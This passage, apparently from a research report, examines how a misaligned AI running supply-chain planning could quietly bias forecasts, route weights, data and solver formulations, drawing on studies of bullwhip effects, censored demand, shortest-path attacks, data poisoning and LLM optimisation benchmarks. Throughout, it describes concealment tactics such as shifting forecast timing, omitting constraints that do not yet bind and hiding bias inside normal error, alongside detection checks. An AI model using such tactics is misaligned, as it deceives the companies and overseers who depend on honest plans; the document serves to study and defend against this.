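Each forecast specifies a product, a site and a week, and an AI could choose all three. Moving 20 pallets of forecast demand from the third week of a month to the first would bring the goods in two weeks early, and a manager who compared only monthly totals would see no error. Repeating a high forecast doesn't keep adding to the surplus if the software subtracts stock on hand before ordering. If the forecast is 120 pallets every week and actual demand is 100, the first week leaves 20 pallets in the warehouse and the next order is for 100, so the surplus stays at 20.

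### Orders that swing more at each step

A false forecast can also affect companies whose systems the AI cannot reach. In the bullwhip effect, orders vary more than sales, and the variation grows at each step from shop to factory. Lee and colleagues report that orders for nappies from Procter & Gamble's distributors varied more than consumer demand could explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' printer orders varied more than customer demand, and orders to the company's chip division varied even more.

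One cause is routine forecast updating. Suppose that half of any rise in demand carries over into the following week, half of that into the week after, and so on. Weekly sales rise from 100 pallets to 110. The retailer orders 110 pallets to replace those it sold, plus about 9 to cover the extra sales it expects over the next four weeks. The supplier therefore sees orders rise by about 19 per cent, although customer demand rose by 10 per cent. If the supplier forecasts from those orders, it exaggerates the change again.

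Lee and colleagues prove that this amplification grows with the lead time. Let ρ be the share of a change in demand that carries over from one week to the next (one half in the example), and let L be the number of weeks that an order must cover. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Their result can be rearranged as

variance of orders / variance of demand = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρᴸ)(1 − ρᴸ⁺¹) / (1 − ρ), for ρ between 0 and 1.

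When ρ is 0.5, the ratio is 2.8 for four weeks and 3.0 for nine, so the false lead time makes little difference. When ρ is 0.9, the ratio rises from 3.5 to 8.2. A false lead time would therefore destabilise orders most for products whose demand changes slowly and persistently. The model assumes that the retailer can return excess stock at no cost. This assumption matters little when demand is large compared with its week-to-week variation.

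The same paper identifies three other causes. Buyers who expect a shortage, real or imagined, order more than they need because suppliers often share out scarce goods in proportion to orders. Temporary price cuts lead buyers to stock up and then stop ordering. Companies also order in batches. Suppose 20 shops each sell 10 units a day and order once every five days. If four shops order each day, the supplier receives orders for about 200 units daily. If all 20 order on Monday, it receives orders for about 1,000 units that day and none for the next four days. An AI that controlled the ordering calendar could cause this change without altering any forecast or the total ordered.

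Large swings in orders would be weak evidence of interference, because they have several innocent explanations. In a 1989 experiment with a supply-chain game, John Sterman attributed them to players overlooking goods they had already ordered. Lee and colleagues replied that rational players with little information about demand could produce the same swings. Croson and Donohue again examined the players' behaviour in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2003). Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues observed unstable orders among AI agents playing the game in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026).

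Some remedies for the bullwhip effect would also limit what a misaligned AI could do. A supplier that sees shop sales as well as orders can notice when the two diverge. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in which a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30 per cent four weeks later, and may change the new figure by up to 15 per cent four weeks after that. The last forecast becomes the order. Two increases could still raise the original figure by 49.5 per cent, so the contract mainly prevents large late changes. Another remedy, letting one company forecast and order for the whole chain, avoids repeated forecasting. However, an AI in that position could affect every company in the chain, and there might be no second forecast to compare with its own.

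### Forecasts that confirm themselves

When a shop sells out, its sales data are censored, meaning they leave out any demand beyond the available stock. Kumar and Mouchtaki note that retail forecasting systems commonly treat sales totals as demand.

Suppose a false forecast has cut the region's order from 126 pallets to 116. The region now sells out in 22 per cent of weeks and records sales of exactly 116 in those weeks. Once the sales history contains only weeks with an order of 116, the 90 per cent quantile of recorded sales is 116. Software that applies the newsvendor rule directly to these records will order 116 again, even if the AI has stopped interfering and someone has deleted the false forecast.

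How long the error lasts depends on the forecasting method. A program that fitted a normal curve to the same sales would estimate a mean of 97.5 and a standard deviation of 16.4, and would next order between 118 and 119. After repeated updates, its orders would settle near 121, but they would also drift down to that level from the correct order of 126 without any interference.

Researchers first studied this kind of decline in airline ticketing, where they call it the spiral-down effect. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) describes an airline that uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers. Some passengers would pay the full fare but take a cheap ticket if they can get one. When the airline reserves fewer seats, more of these passengers buy cheap tickets, full-fare sales fall, and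 the airline reserves fewer seats still. In one example with 100 seats, the best number to reserve is 95, but the airline's mistaken model gives 70 before any sales data are added. In ten simulated runs, the airline started by reserving all 100 seats and updated the number after each flight. The number fell towards zero, the worst possible value.

Stock systems can decline in a similar way. In *Censored Data Forecasting*, Pedregal and Trapero (2024) simulated a year of daily orders for one product, with forecasts based on past sales. When the target was to meet all demand on 90 per cent of days, the system did so on 76.0 per cent. When the target was 80 per cent, it did so on only 50.9 per cent, and lost sales rose from 690 units to 3,522. Under the newsvendor rule, lowering the shortage cost from 9 to 4 reduces the target from 90 to 80 per cent. Without feedback, this change would reduce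 service by 10 percentage points, but in the simulation service fell by 25. Pedregal and Trapero call the sharp decline unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecasts. If an AI agent had taken over the manager's work, the correction would depend on the agent.

In these stock examples, demand stays the same and only the record of it changes. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative and gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely. In logistics, if a low forecast repeatedly leaves a shelf empty, customers may stop coming, and the forecast then becomes true. Other forecasts are self-negating. If a shortage warning prompts an extra order that prevents the shortage, the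 warning looks mistaken.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining it on the outcomes it helped to produce gives the same model. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the outcomes don't react too strongly to the forecasts and the measure of error is well behaved. But a stable model need not be the most accurate one. In a version of their coin-flip example, the forecaster announces a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where both probabilities are 0.75. The average squared error is smaller at θ = 0.33, because the higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable, even though it no longer matches the true probability.

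Later work found larger gaps. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the largest error. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an efficient method can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they influence. He also shows that such forecasts can pass every statistical comparison with those outcomes and still explain none of the variation in them. If a company's forecasts helped determine its results, a good match between the two is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are sound.

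### Comparing forecasts with later sales

Planners usually check a forecast with a tracking signal. They add up the weekly errors, counting sales above the forecast as positive and sales below it as negative, and divide the sum by the average size of an error. Random errors tend to cancel out, while a consistent bias accumulates.

Suppose the company investigates when the signal rises above 4 or falls below -4. With a forecast of 90 and true demand averaging 100, the signal rises by about 0.56 a week if sales records capture all demand, so it reaches 4 after seven or eight weeks on average. If the region orders 116 pallets, some demand goes unrecorded when stock runs out. This slows the rise to 0.49 a week and delays the investigation by only about one week. A generous safety stock therefore keeps the check working fairly well.

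With little safety stock, the check can fail completely. If someone also set the shortage cost equal to the surplus cost, the company would order exactly its forecast of 90. Sales could then never exceed the forecast and would average 86, so the signal would turn negative. A planner who trusted it would lower the forecast further, even though customers want 100 pallets a week.

Small biases are also difficult to detect, because random errors can produce the same signal. A forecast that is 3 per cent too low would take about 21 weeks to push the signal to 4, and by then an unbiased forecast would have a roughly even chance of being beyond 4 in either direction. Adding up the errors of many products helps, because their random variations partly cancel. This would expose a bias shared by all of them, but not one that raised some forecasts and lowered others. A check on forecast errors also depends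 on accurate sales figures. In an experiment in Naveiro's *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021), altered sales records reduced a supermarket's stock order without triggering a statistical monitor.

A better check for censored sales is to count how often the stock runs out. If each unit short costs 9 and each unit left over costs 1, the newsvendor rule implies selling out in about 10 per cent of weeks. With an order of 116, stock runs out in 22 per cent of weeks, so the order is too low, though this rate doesn't show by how much. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) likewise advises managers to concentrate on measuring lost sales.

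Companies can occasionally order far more than usual to learn how much demand they are missing. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculate the value of such orders for a method that takes account of which periods sold out. They measure the extra cost compared with the best possible order, under the least favourable pattern of demand. With 50 past observations, replacing one censored observation (from a period that sold out, so sales may understate demand) with an uncensored one reduces this extra cost by about 23.5 per cent, and replacing five reduces it by about 61 per cent. The benefit doesn't last as long for software that treats all sales as demand, because later censored observations far outnumber the few uncensored ones.

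The company could also ask for a forecast under each action it might take, such as predicted sales with 116 pallets in stock and with 140. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that asking for forecasts this way can remove a forecast's influence on its own accuracy. But the company can test only the prediction for the amount it stocks. If the same AI makes the forecasts and places the orders, it also chooses which of its predictions can be tested.

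## Experiments that tamper with the inputs of forecasting and routing systems

In the two-route network, a person can work out by hand which false freight rate moves pallets from North to South. Researchers have used computers to do the same in networks with more than 100,000 links. Others have altered sales histories, survey data and price forecasts, and measured how the resulting decisions changed. All of these experiments are simulations, and none involves an AI with aims of its own.

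### Making a chosen route the shortest

Suppose a truck can take three routes from a port to a warehouse. Two of them start on different roads, one taking 5 hours and the other 6, that meet at a junction, where a 4-hour road continues to the warehouse. The third is a separate coast road that takes 12 hours. A route planner that minimizes travel time picks the 9-hour route. Someone who wanted the truck on the coast road could add false hours to the records of the other roads, and the problem is to find the fewest hours that would be enough.

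Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Edge Weight Perturbations to Attack Shortest Paths*, call this the Force Path problem. Every link in the network has a weight, such as its length or travel time. The attacker can see all the weights, and wants a particular target route to be the shortest between its two ends. The attacker may raise any weight but not lower it, and the increases must add up to no more than a fixed budget. The smallest sufficient budget is the solution of a linear programme:

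Minimise the sum of all increases

subject to: every rival route is at least as long as the target after the increases,

no link on the target route changes, and no increase is negative.

The attacker loses nothing by leaving the target route unchanged, because adding hours to it would only make it harder for that route to be the shortest. The problem is one of inverse optimisation for a single journey.

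The programme has one constraint for every rival route, and there may be far too many to list. If 20 sites are all linked to one another, more than 6 quadrillion routes between any two of them pass through every site. Miller and colleagues' method, PATHPERTURB, avoids the list by repeatedly calling an ordinary shortest-path routine. In the example, it could work like this:

1. The routine finds the 9-hour route. The linear programme receives its first constraint, that this route must gain at least 3 hours, and adds all 3 to the 5-hour road.
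2. The routine runs again on the new figures and finds the 10-hour route. The programme receives a second constraint, that this route must gain at least 2 hours.
3. The programme starts afresh with both constraints. Adding 3 hours to the road that the two routes share satisfies both, and no smaller total does.
4. The routine finds no route shorter than 12 hours, so the method stops. A tiny further increase would break the tie with the coast road.

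The routine is fast, and each call either finds a violated constraint or proves that none is left. With such a test, however many constraints there are, the ellipsoid method can solve the linear programme to any chosen precision in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. PATHPERTURB uses a different technique that lacks this guarantee but is faster in practice.

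Miller and colleagues tested PATHPERTURB on six kinds of synthetic network, each with about 160,000 links, and on seven real networks, including the roads of Pennsylvania and of the north-eastern United States. They ran 100 trials for each network, with the 100th, 200th, 400th and 800th shortest routes as targets. They compared it with a greedy method that repeatedly takes the current shortest route and lengthens one link on it. In the example, the greedy method would add 3 hours to the 5-hour road and then 2 hours to the 6-hour road, for a total of 5 hours. PATHPERTURB mostly needed between 25 per cent and just over 50 per cent less added length than the greedy method, but typically took about ten times as long to run. The reductions on road networks were among the largest.

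A route that ranks 800th may not be much of a detour. In a street grid with equal blocks, more than 100 trillion equally short routes connect two corners that are 25 blocks apart in each direction. Real roads also allow many small variations on the same route. Miller and colleagues report budgets relative to the greedy method, so their results don't show how large the false increases were compared with the true travel times, or how noticeable they would be in a company's records.

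Their networks also have no capacity limits. A shortest-path routine sends everything down one route, while a company's planning model often has to split the flow between routes, as in the two-route network.

### Deleting links

An attacker might instead delete links. An AI could do this by removing entries from a company's list of permitted routes. In the example, deleting the road from the junction to the warehouse leaves only the coast road.

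In *PATHATTACK*, Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2021) call this version Force Path Cut and prove that it is NP-complete. A linear programme can divide 3 extra hours among several roads in any proportion, but here the attacker has to make a yes-or-no choice about putting each road on the list.

Their proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a given budget is enough to separate three sites, A, B and C, from one another by removing roads. They add a new road between each pair of sites, longer than any old route and too expensive to remove. They make the new road from A to C slightly shorter than the other two combined and choose it as the target. If any old route between two of the sites survived, it would provide a shorter way from A to C, either directly or through B. The attacker therefore has to cut every old route between the sites, which separates them in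 the original network. A fast method for Force Path Cut would therefore also solve the older problem quickly.

In practice, the problem was usually manageable. The PATHATTACK method again calls a shortest-path routine to find rival routes, then looks for a low-cost set of links whose removal blocks them all. It found the lowest-cost set in over 98 per cent of more than 20,000 experiments. On road networks, its sets cost only slightly less to remove than those found by a simple greedy method.

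A longer study by Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2022), *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges*, proves that even getting arbitrarily close to the lowest cost is hard in the worst case. Their method still found the lowest-cost deletions in over 86 per cent of these experiments. They also studied an attacker who cares only that the route passes through a particular link or site, as would an AI that wanted goods to pass through a certain depot. Quick methods did as well as a much slower search in most networks, but often did worse on grids and on roads with artificial travel times.

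The difficulty also depends on how the attacker counts changes. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work on an NP-hard version of the problem, in which altering a weight counts as a fixed amount, however large the alteration. An AI trying to alter as few records as possible would therefore face a harder calculation than one trying to keep the total size of its changes small.

These hardness results give a company little protection, because they concern finding the smallest set of changes, and a larger set would redirect the truck just as well. An AI would need the smallest set only if larger changes were more likely to expose it.

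### A defence that publishes altered weights

*Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2023) proposes PATHDEFENSE, a countermeasure against link deletions. The network operator publishes slightly false weights that make the attacker's likely target routes look longer. The attacker then has to delete more links to make a target route the shortest, and may run out of budget. In the paper's simplest example, the altered weights raise the number of deletions needed from one to three. The operator has to balance this benefit against the harm to honest users, who may take longer routes and find that the published distances are wrong.

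Finding the best weights is NP-hard when the operator's first priority is to prevent an attack. PATHDEFENSE therefore raises one weight at a time, choosing whichever increase leaves the lowest probability of attack. Miller and colleagues tested it on synthetic networks with 250 nodes and on four real networks, including US air routes and British metro lines. The probability of attack typically fell below one in a million, and the cost to users rose by less than 5 per cent in over 87 per cent of cases. In the metro network, the cost of wrong distances rose sharply after about 100 rounds because passengers had few ways to avoid the altered links.

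The operator in these tests knows the attacker's method and the probabilities of different targets and budgets. Miller and colleagues don't guarantee how well PATHDEFENSE performs in general. PATHDEFENSE also wouldn't stop an AI that could edit the published weights. A company that used it for freight planning would have to keep the true rates somewhere else. Otherwise, a mismatch between a recorded rate and an invoice would no longer be a sign of tampering.

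### Altered histories and reversed decisions

In Naveiro's simulation, a supermarket uses 70 days of sales to forecast how much of one product it will sell from Friday to Sunday, and then chooses its stock with the newsvendor rule. With the true records, the best stock is 136 units. An attacker who falsified the last three weeks of sales reduced it to 116, the level the attacker had chosen in advance. (Naveiro describes the aim as a cut of at least 20 per cent, but the reduction is about 15 per cent.)

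The same approach worked on a yes-or-no decision. A company was considering an advertisement on a web page, which would pay off only if the page had about 105 visitors or more. Without tampering, the forecast was about 80, and fake visits raised it above the threshold. In both experiments, the system that monitored the forecasts did not flag some of the alterations.

Naveiro assumes a powerful attacker, such as an insider, who knows the company's costs and prices, the whole forecasting model and all the data the model receives. An AI that ran the forecasting software might know nearly as much. But the simulation leaves out the supermarket's physical stock and tills. In a real supermarket, false sales figures would not match the takings or the number of units left in stock, unless the attacker altered those records too.

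Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, reversed a decision by deleting 7 of 919 radon measurements from homes in Minnesota. A regulator has to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work to reduce the gas, at a cost of 2,000. With all the data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the work is worthwhile. After the deletions, it falls to 1,976, so the regulator should do nothing. All seven homes were in other counties, but they affected the Lake County estimate because the statistical model uses data from the whole state to improve its figures for each county.

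The deletions changed the estimate by only about 10 per cent, but that was enough to change the decision because it was already close. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County for that reason. A logistics plan can be just as close to changing, as in the two-route network.

In another of their experiments, they tried to change one estimate in a statistical model from about 2 to 0 by deleting or duplicating up to 100 of the 200 simulated observations. They succeeded, but a second estimate, which they had not tried to control, moved from about -0.8 to 0.7. When they also tried to keep the model's other results unchanged, the first estimate fell only to about 0.5. An AI that altered data to change one forecast might similarly change others, and someone might notice those changes first.

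Naveiro and colleagues also suggest using the method defensively. A company could calculate which few records would reverse an important decision if they were missing, and check those records before acting. They assume the attacker knows the data, the model and how the decision-maker values each outcome, which a company auditing its own decisions would normally know too.

### False price forecasts in production scheduling

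Factories that use a lot of electricity can save money by producing more when power is cheap, if they can store the product. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (July 2026) tested how much of this saving would remain if someone manipulated the price forecasts. A program uses the forecasts to decide when to produce, within limits on capacity and storage, much as a company might use forecast freight rates to decide when to ship.

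In a simulation by Kortmann and Cramer, a neural network forecasts hourly prices on the German electricity market from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. An attacker with full knowledge of the network alters its inputs. They compared two kinds of alteration. One pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original values, and the other pushed it towards a mirror image of the day's prices, in which cheap hours look expensive and vice versa.

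The first kind caused forecast errors two to three times as large as the second kind did, but the second kind cost the factory more. Large errors of the first kind tended to shift the whole day's prices up or down. If the factory must produce a fixed amount each day, adding 20 euros to every hourly price raises the cost of every schedule by the same amount, so the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. Freight rates behave in the same way. In the two-route network, raising North's rate alone can move pallets to the other route, but adding 20 to both rates does not. Kortmann and Cramer explain their result in terms of critical regions.

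A company that monitors only the average size of its forecast errors could therefore miss the most harmful ones. For this kind of planning, it would also need to check whether the forecasts rank the hours or routes correctly.

Kortmann and Cramer judged from graphs that a person might overlook changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation in each input. With changes within that limit, flexible scheduling kept about 90 per cent of its financial advantage over steady production. They also modelled four industrial processes, and the table shows the effect of the mirror-image method on each in November 2024. The large changes are five times the size of the small ones.

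| Process | Saving with true inputs (€) | Loss from small changes (€) | Saving kept | Loss from large changes (€) | Saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 81,000 | 2,900 | 96% | 60,400 | 25% |
| Chlorine and alkali | 9,000 | 600 | 93% | 8,000 | 11% |
| Aluminium | 305,000 | 16,800 | 94% | 401,500 | -32% |
| Hydrogen from water | 896,000 | 40,900 | 95% | 785,500 | 12% |

The large changes left the aluminium plant worse off than if it had ignored prices and produced at a steady rate. Even the small changes cost the hydrogen plant 40,900 euros in a month, less than 1 per cent of its electricity bill.

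In a separate test, Kortmann and Cramer varied a plant's spare capacity. Flexible scheduling reduced electricity costs by 3.2 per cent with 5 per cent spare capacity and by 8.3 per cent with 50 per cent. The more flexible plants also lost more money when the forecasts were false, though they kept a similar share of their savings. South's spare capacity exposes the two-route network to larger losses from false forecasts in the same way.

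Even the large changes could not eliminate the savings in summer, because solar power then gives daily prices a strong pattern, but in some winter months they removed nearly all of the savings. Kortmann and Cramer point out that a real attacker would rarely know the full forecasting network and so might do less damage. But they also expect that a better-designed attack might cause larger losses, because the mirror image is a simple rule that ignores the plant's storage and capacity.

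Decision-focused learning trains a forecasting model to produce good decisions, even at the expense of accurate forecasts. In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) slightly altered the inputs of ten such methods and one conventional method. On a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, the models that had made the best decisions resisted alterations designed to spoil their forecasts but were the most vulnerable to alterations designed to spoil their decisions. Results on portfolio and shortest-route problems were fairly robust to both kinds of alteration.

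### Precise control and modest losses

The attacker in Miller and colleagues' study can make any route the shortest, given a large enough budget. Small changes to Kortmann and Cramer's data removed only about a tenth of the savings. The type of planning problem doesn't fully explain this difference, because shortest routes were also hard to disturb in Farhat's experiments.

The attackers' different levels of access explain part of this. Miller and colleagues' attacker directly sets the weights that the shortest-path routine uses. Farhat altered pictures of terrain, and Kortmann and Cramer altered forecasts of weather and demand. In both cases a neural network then calculated the costs, so the attacker could produce only costs that the network would give for slightly different inputs. An AI that can edit a company's freight rates has the same direct control as Miller and colleagues' attacker,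 and much more than an AI that can change only the data behind a rate forecast.

The limits on the changes also differ. PATHPERTURB calculates how large the increases must be, and the attacker then decides whether increases that large are feasible. Kortmann and Cramer set the largest permitted change in advance and measured what changes within that limit could achieve. When they raised the limit fivefold, most of the savings disappeared.

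The two studies also measure different outcomes. For Miller and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the chosen route becomes the shortest, however much worse that route really is. Kortmann and Cramer measure the effect in euros. Recording North's rate as 105 is a complete success by the first measure, but a minor problem by the second, because it adds only 1.6 per cent to freight costs. In the most flexible plant, the largest changes replaced about 45 per cent of the variables that define the best corner point, yet the plant paid no more for electricity than it would have with steady production.

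A small financial loss is therefore weak evidence that a plan has stayed the same. The scheduling results are more relevant to an AI trying to waste money through slightly false forecasts, and the routing results to one trying to send a particular consignment through a particular place. The routing results suggest that calculating how to do this would not be a serious obstacle.

All of these attackers know a great deal about the system they are attacking. That is probably unrealistic for an outsider, but reasonable for an AI that a company has put in charge of planning and that can read the model and its data. The simulations are less realistic about everyone else. They include no planner who asks why a truck is taking the coast road, no carrier with a contract for a share of the traffic on the usual route, and no drivers. A real driver could report that the stretch from the junction to the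 warehouse takes 4 hours, not the 7 in the false record, but no driver would be there to notice if the planner sent every truck along the coast.

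## Experiments with language models as solvers, modellers and ordering agents

In the routing and scheduling experiments, the attacker changed the inputs to software that someone else had written. A language model can also do part of the planning itself. Researchers have tested language models in four roles, which differ in what the model controls and what another person or program can check.

| Role | What the AI controls | What someone else can check |
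|---|---|---|
| Finding the plan directly | Every quantity in the plan | Whether the plan obeys the constraints, and what it costs |
| Writing the formulation for a solver | The objective, the constraints and often the numbers in them | The formulation, against the company's rules and records |
| Writing a new algorithm | The method behind every later plan | The code, and its results on test problems |
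| Placing orders without a solver | Each order | Spending limits, past orders, and costs after the event |

These experiments measure accidental errors. The researchers didn't ask the models to bias a plan and don't report any model doing so unprompted. The results show how many errors get past the usual checks, which a deliberate change would also have to pass. They don't show how well a model could choose a change to produce a particular outcome, or whether it would try.

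### Planning with and without a solver

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) surveys the first three roles. In the direct approach, a language model proposes a plan, receives a score for it and tries to improve it. OPRO, a 2024 system that used GPT-4 and PaLM 2, performed worse on problems with more than about 20 variables. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of places, simple rules of thumb beat every language model tested. Those models are now several generations old. In 2025, another team trained a small model to turn a written problem straight into a plan. Its plans came within 1 to 8 per cent of the best possible result on seven kinds of hard problem.

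A language model that writes a formulation needs only one to ten calls per problem, and the solver can handle millions of variables. Peran and colleagues rate this approach highest for auditability, because a reviewer can read the formulation and the solver can prove that its plan is the best one for that formulation. They rate direct planning lowest. A reviewer can add up a plan's cost and check that the plan stays within the capacities, but needs a solver to find out what a better plan would have cost. If honest models' plans usually cost a few per cent more than the best plan, a dishonest model could deliberately choose a plan that is worse by a similar amount without standing out, much as a corrupted solver could return a worse plan within a cost tolerance.

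In the third role, a language model writes many candidate algorithms, a computer scores them on test problems, and the model revises the best ones. Google's AlphaEvolve used this method to find a scheduling rule that Google now uses on Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to its machines. The finished algorithm runs without the language model, so any bias in it would last as long as the code stayed in use, even if the AI had lost all access. Peran and colleagues rate auditability in this role as medium, since people can read the code but no solver certifies its plans. Tests of average cost would also miss some biases. For example, an algorithm that favoured one depot whenever two plans cost nearly the same would score almost as well as a neutral one.

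### Formulations that run but describe the wrong problem

A solver stops with an error if the code refers to an undefined variable. If the code leaves out a capacity limit, the problem is still valid, so the solver returns an optimal plan for it. Peran and colleagues call errors of the second kind silent formulation failures. They report that pure coding errors, which an error message can help to fix, account for only 21 to 31 per cent of failures.

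*ReLoop*, a 2026 paper by Lian and co-authors, tested models on 190 retail planning problems with hand-checked answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a formulation that the solver could solve for 173 of the problems (91.1 per cent), but a correct one for only 1 (0.5 per cent). A Claude Opus model wrote fewer solvable formulations (72.1 per cent) but far more correct ones (22.6 per cent). Both models are behind the current frontier, and the problems are unusually demanding because several constraints affect the answer at once. On NL4Opt, an older set of simple problems, the best system in the survey scored 97.3 per cent.

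Low scores can also come from faulty tests. *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists reviewed three widely used sets of harder problems and found that 41 to 51 per cent of the items needed correction or clarification. A 20-billion-parameter model scored 40 to 60 per cent on the original versions and 70 to 90 per cent on the corrected ones. GPT-5, with five attempts at each problem, reached about 83 per cent on the industrial set and about 90 per cent on the other two. Strong models therefore make fewer silent errors than the DeepSeek figure suggests, but they still make some.

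Most of these tests compare only the optimal value with a reference answer, so they can miss a wrong formulation. Suppose a language model formulates the two-route problem but omits South's limit of 60 pallets. The omission doesn't change the best plan, 80 pallets North and 20 South, because that plan uses only a third of South's capacity. But if, for example, North's rate rose to 105, the correct formulation would send 60 pallets South, while the faulty one would send all 100.

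The survey's example comes from *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025), which gave a language model an aircraft assignment problem. The model's formulation had the right optimal value but only two of the four correct constraints. It left out the capacity limits and the requirement that each decision be yes or no, and it added a constraint that didn't belong.

In *OptiMind*, Zhang and colleagues had experts inspect 30 randomly chosen formulations that gave the right optimal value, and all 30 were correct. With a sample that small, up to about 10 per cent of such formulations could still be wrong, but the result suggests that accidental errors of this kind are uncommon on standard problems.

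The audit is less reassuring about deliberate omissions. A misaligned model could choose to omit a limit that doesn't affect today's answer, whereas accidental omissions aren't selected for being hard to notice. A reviewer who found the gap would also have little reason to suspect intent, because models often omit constraints by mistake. Peran and colleagues rank missing or incorrect constraints as the most common formulation error, and the *OptiMind* experts saw models repeatedly omit capacity limits from facility and production problems.

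### Tests that look beyond the answer

*ReLoop* includes a test for missing constraints that changes a parameter and solves the problem again to see whether the result changes. In the two-route network, the tester could cut South's capacity from 60 pallets to 10. The correct formulation would then have no feasible plan, because the routes could carry only 90 pallets. The faulty one would still return 80/20, which reveals the omission. The change has to be large enough, because cutting South's capacity to 50 would leave the answer the same in both versions.

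The tester also has to know which number in the code is South's capacity. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) identifies this as a hidden assumption in such tests and notes that *ReLoop* uses a language model to identify what each number represents. The paper proposes that a language model first write a table of the parameters and their meanings, which a program can check, and that a separate step then generate the formulation. This makes accidental mix-ups easier to find. If the same misaligned AI carried out both steps, it could make the table and the code agree but still be wrong about the company's routes.

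Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, use formal logic to compare a written mathematical model with the code meant to implement it. Their program searches for a plan that one version permits and the other forbids. If the written model included South's limit and the code did not, the search could return 30 pallets North and 70 South as a counterexample. If the search proves no such plan exists, the two versions permit exactly the same plans. Another search checks whether both versions rank those plans in the same order. The method covers linear problems, including those with whole-number decisions, and checks one set of numbers at a time.

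On 3,034 problems, the mathematics and code matched in 43.2 per cent of the original outputs, and in 88.2 per cent after the program rebuilt one version from the other where necessary. Only 40.2 per cent of the final outputs both matched and had the correct answer, so in nearly half, the mathematics and code agreed but gave a wrong answer.

Agreement between two documents is weak evidence if the same AI wrote both. *ORSMT* can also check each document against requirements taken from the original problem text, which can reveal a limit that both omit. It reports any requirement it can't translate as undecided. This test would be useful to a company worried about deliberate influence if a person or an independent program supplied the list of requirements.

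When several agents plan different parts of a network, testing each one separately can also miss errors. *OptiLoop* (2026) found that some faulty formulations looked sound in isolation and failed only when the agents had to coordinate.

### Numbers the model has to find for itself

Most tests put every number in the problem description. In a company, someone has to find the right column in a table, calculate a value from other entries, or forecast one that doesn't exist yet. NLData2Opt, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests all three tasks. They moved the numbers in 1,126 problems from existing collections into separate tables. In some versions they added misleading columns, or replaced a parameter with either the quantities needed to calculate it or at least seven past observations from which the model had to predict the next value.

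They tested ten models directly, with one attempt per problem: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and four open models from Meta and Mistral. All ten are less capable than the best models of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, and the table shows its scores on the full benchmark. A formulation scores 1 if its optimal value is exactly right, loses points in proportion to any error, and scores 0 if the code does not run.

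| Where the numbers come from | Textbook problems | Easier school-level problems | Harder undergraduate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem text | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Separate tables | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Separate tables with misleading columns | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Some calculated from other entries | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| One predicted from past values | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Several predicted, with misleading columns | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

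Much of the loss comes from code that fails to run. In the smaller sample that Liu and colleagues used to compare all the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero even when the problem text contained every number. That probably reflects trouble with AMPL, the required modelling language, more than an inability to formulate simple problems. Code that ran also often gave wrong answers. When models had to calculate a parameter, 42 per cent of all formulations ran, but only 8 per cent of all formulations gave exactly the right optimal value.

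The forecasts were usually close. When one value was missing, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted it exactly in 53 per cent of cases, and its predictions were about 96 per cent accurate on average. In another comparison, giving it the true value barely changed its score, from 0.74 to 0.73. The model had more difficulty putting the number in the right place in the formulation.

The prediction task gives the AI the best opportunity for deliberate influence, because nobody can look up the correct value when the plan is made, and ordinary forecast errors can hide a small bias. The resulting plan would also lose little under the scoring rule. A formulation that led to the 40/60 plan in the two-route network, with an optimal value of 10,240 instead of 10,080, would score 0.98.

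### Feedback from the solver

Liu and colleagues gave each model one attempt, but an AI agent can run its code, read the result and try again. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks. Its OptiCycle method gives a model up to ten rounds of writing and running code. OptiState adds a written formulation that the model can revise as it works.

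| Model | One attempt | OptiCycle | OptiState |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5% | 67.0% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.5% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.5% | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 67.4% | 68.8% |

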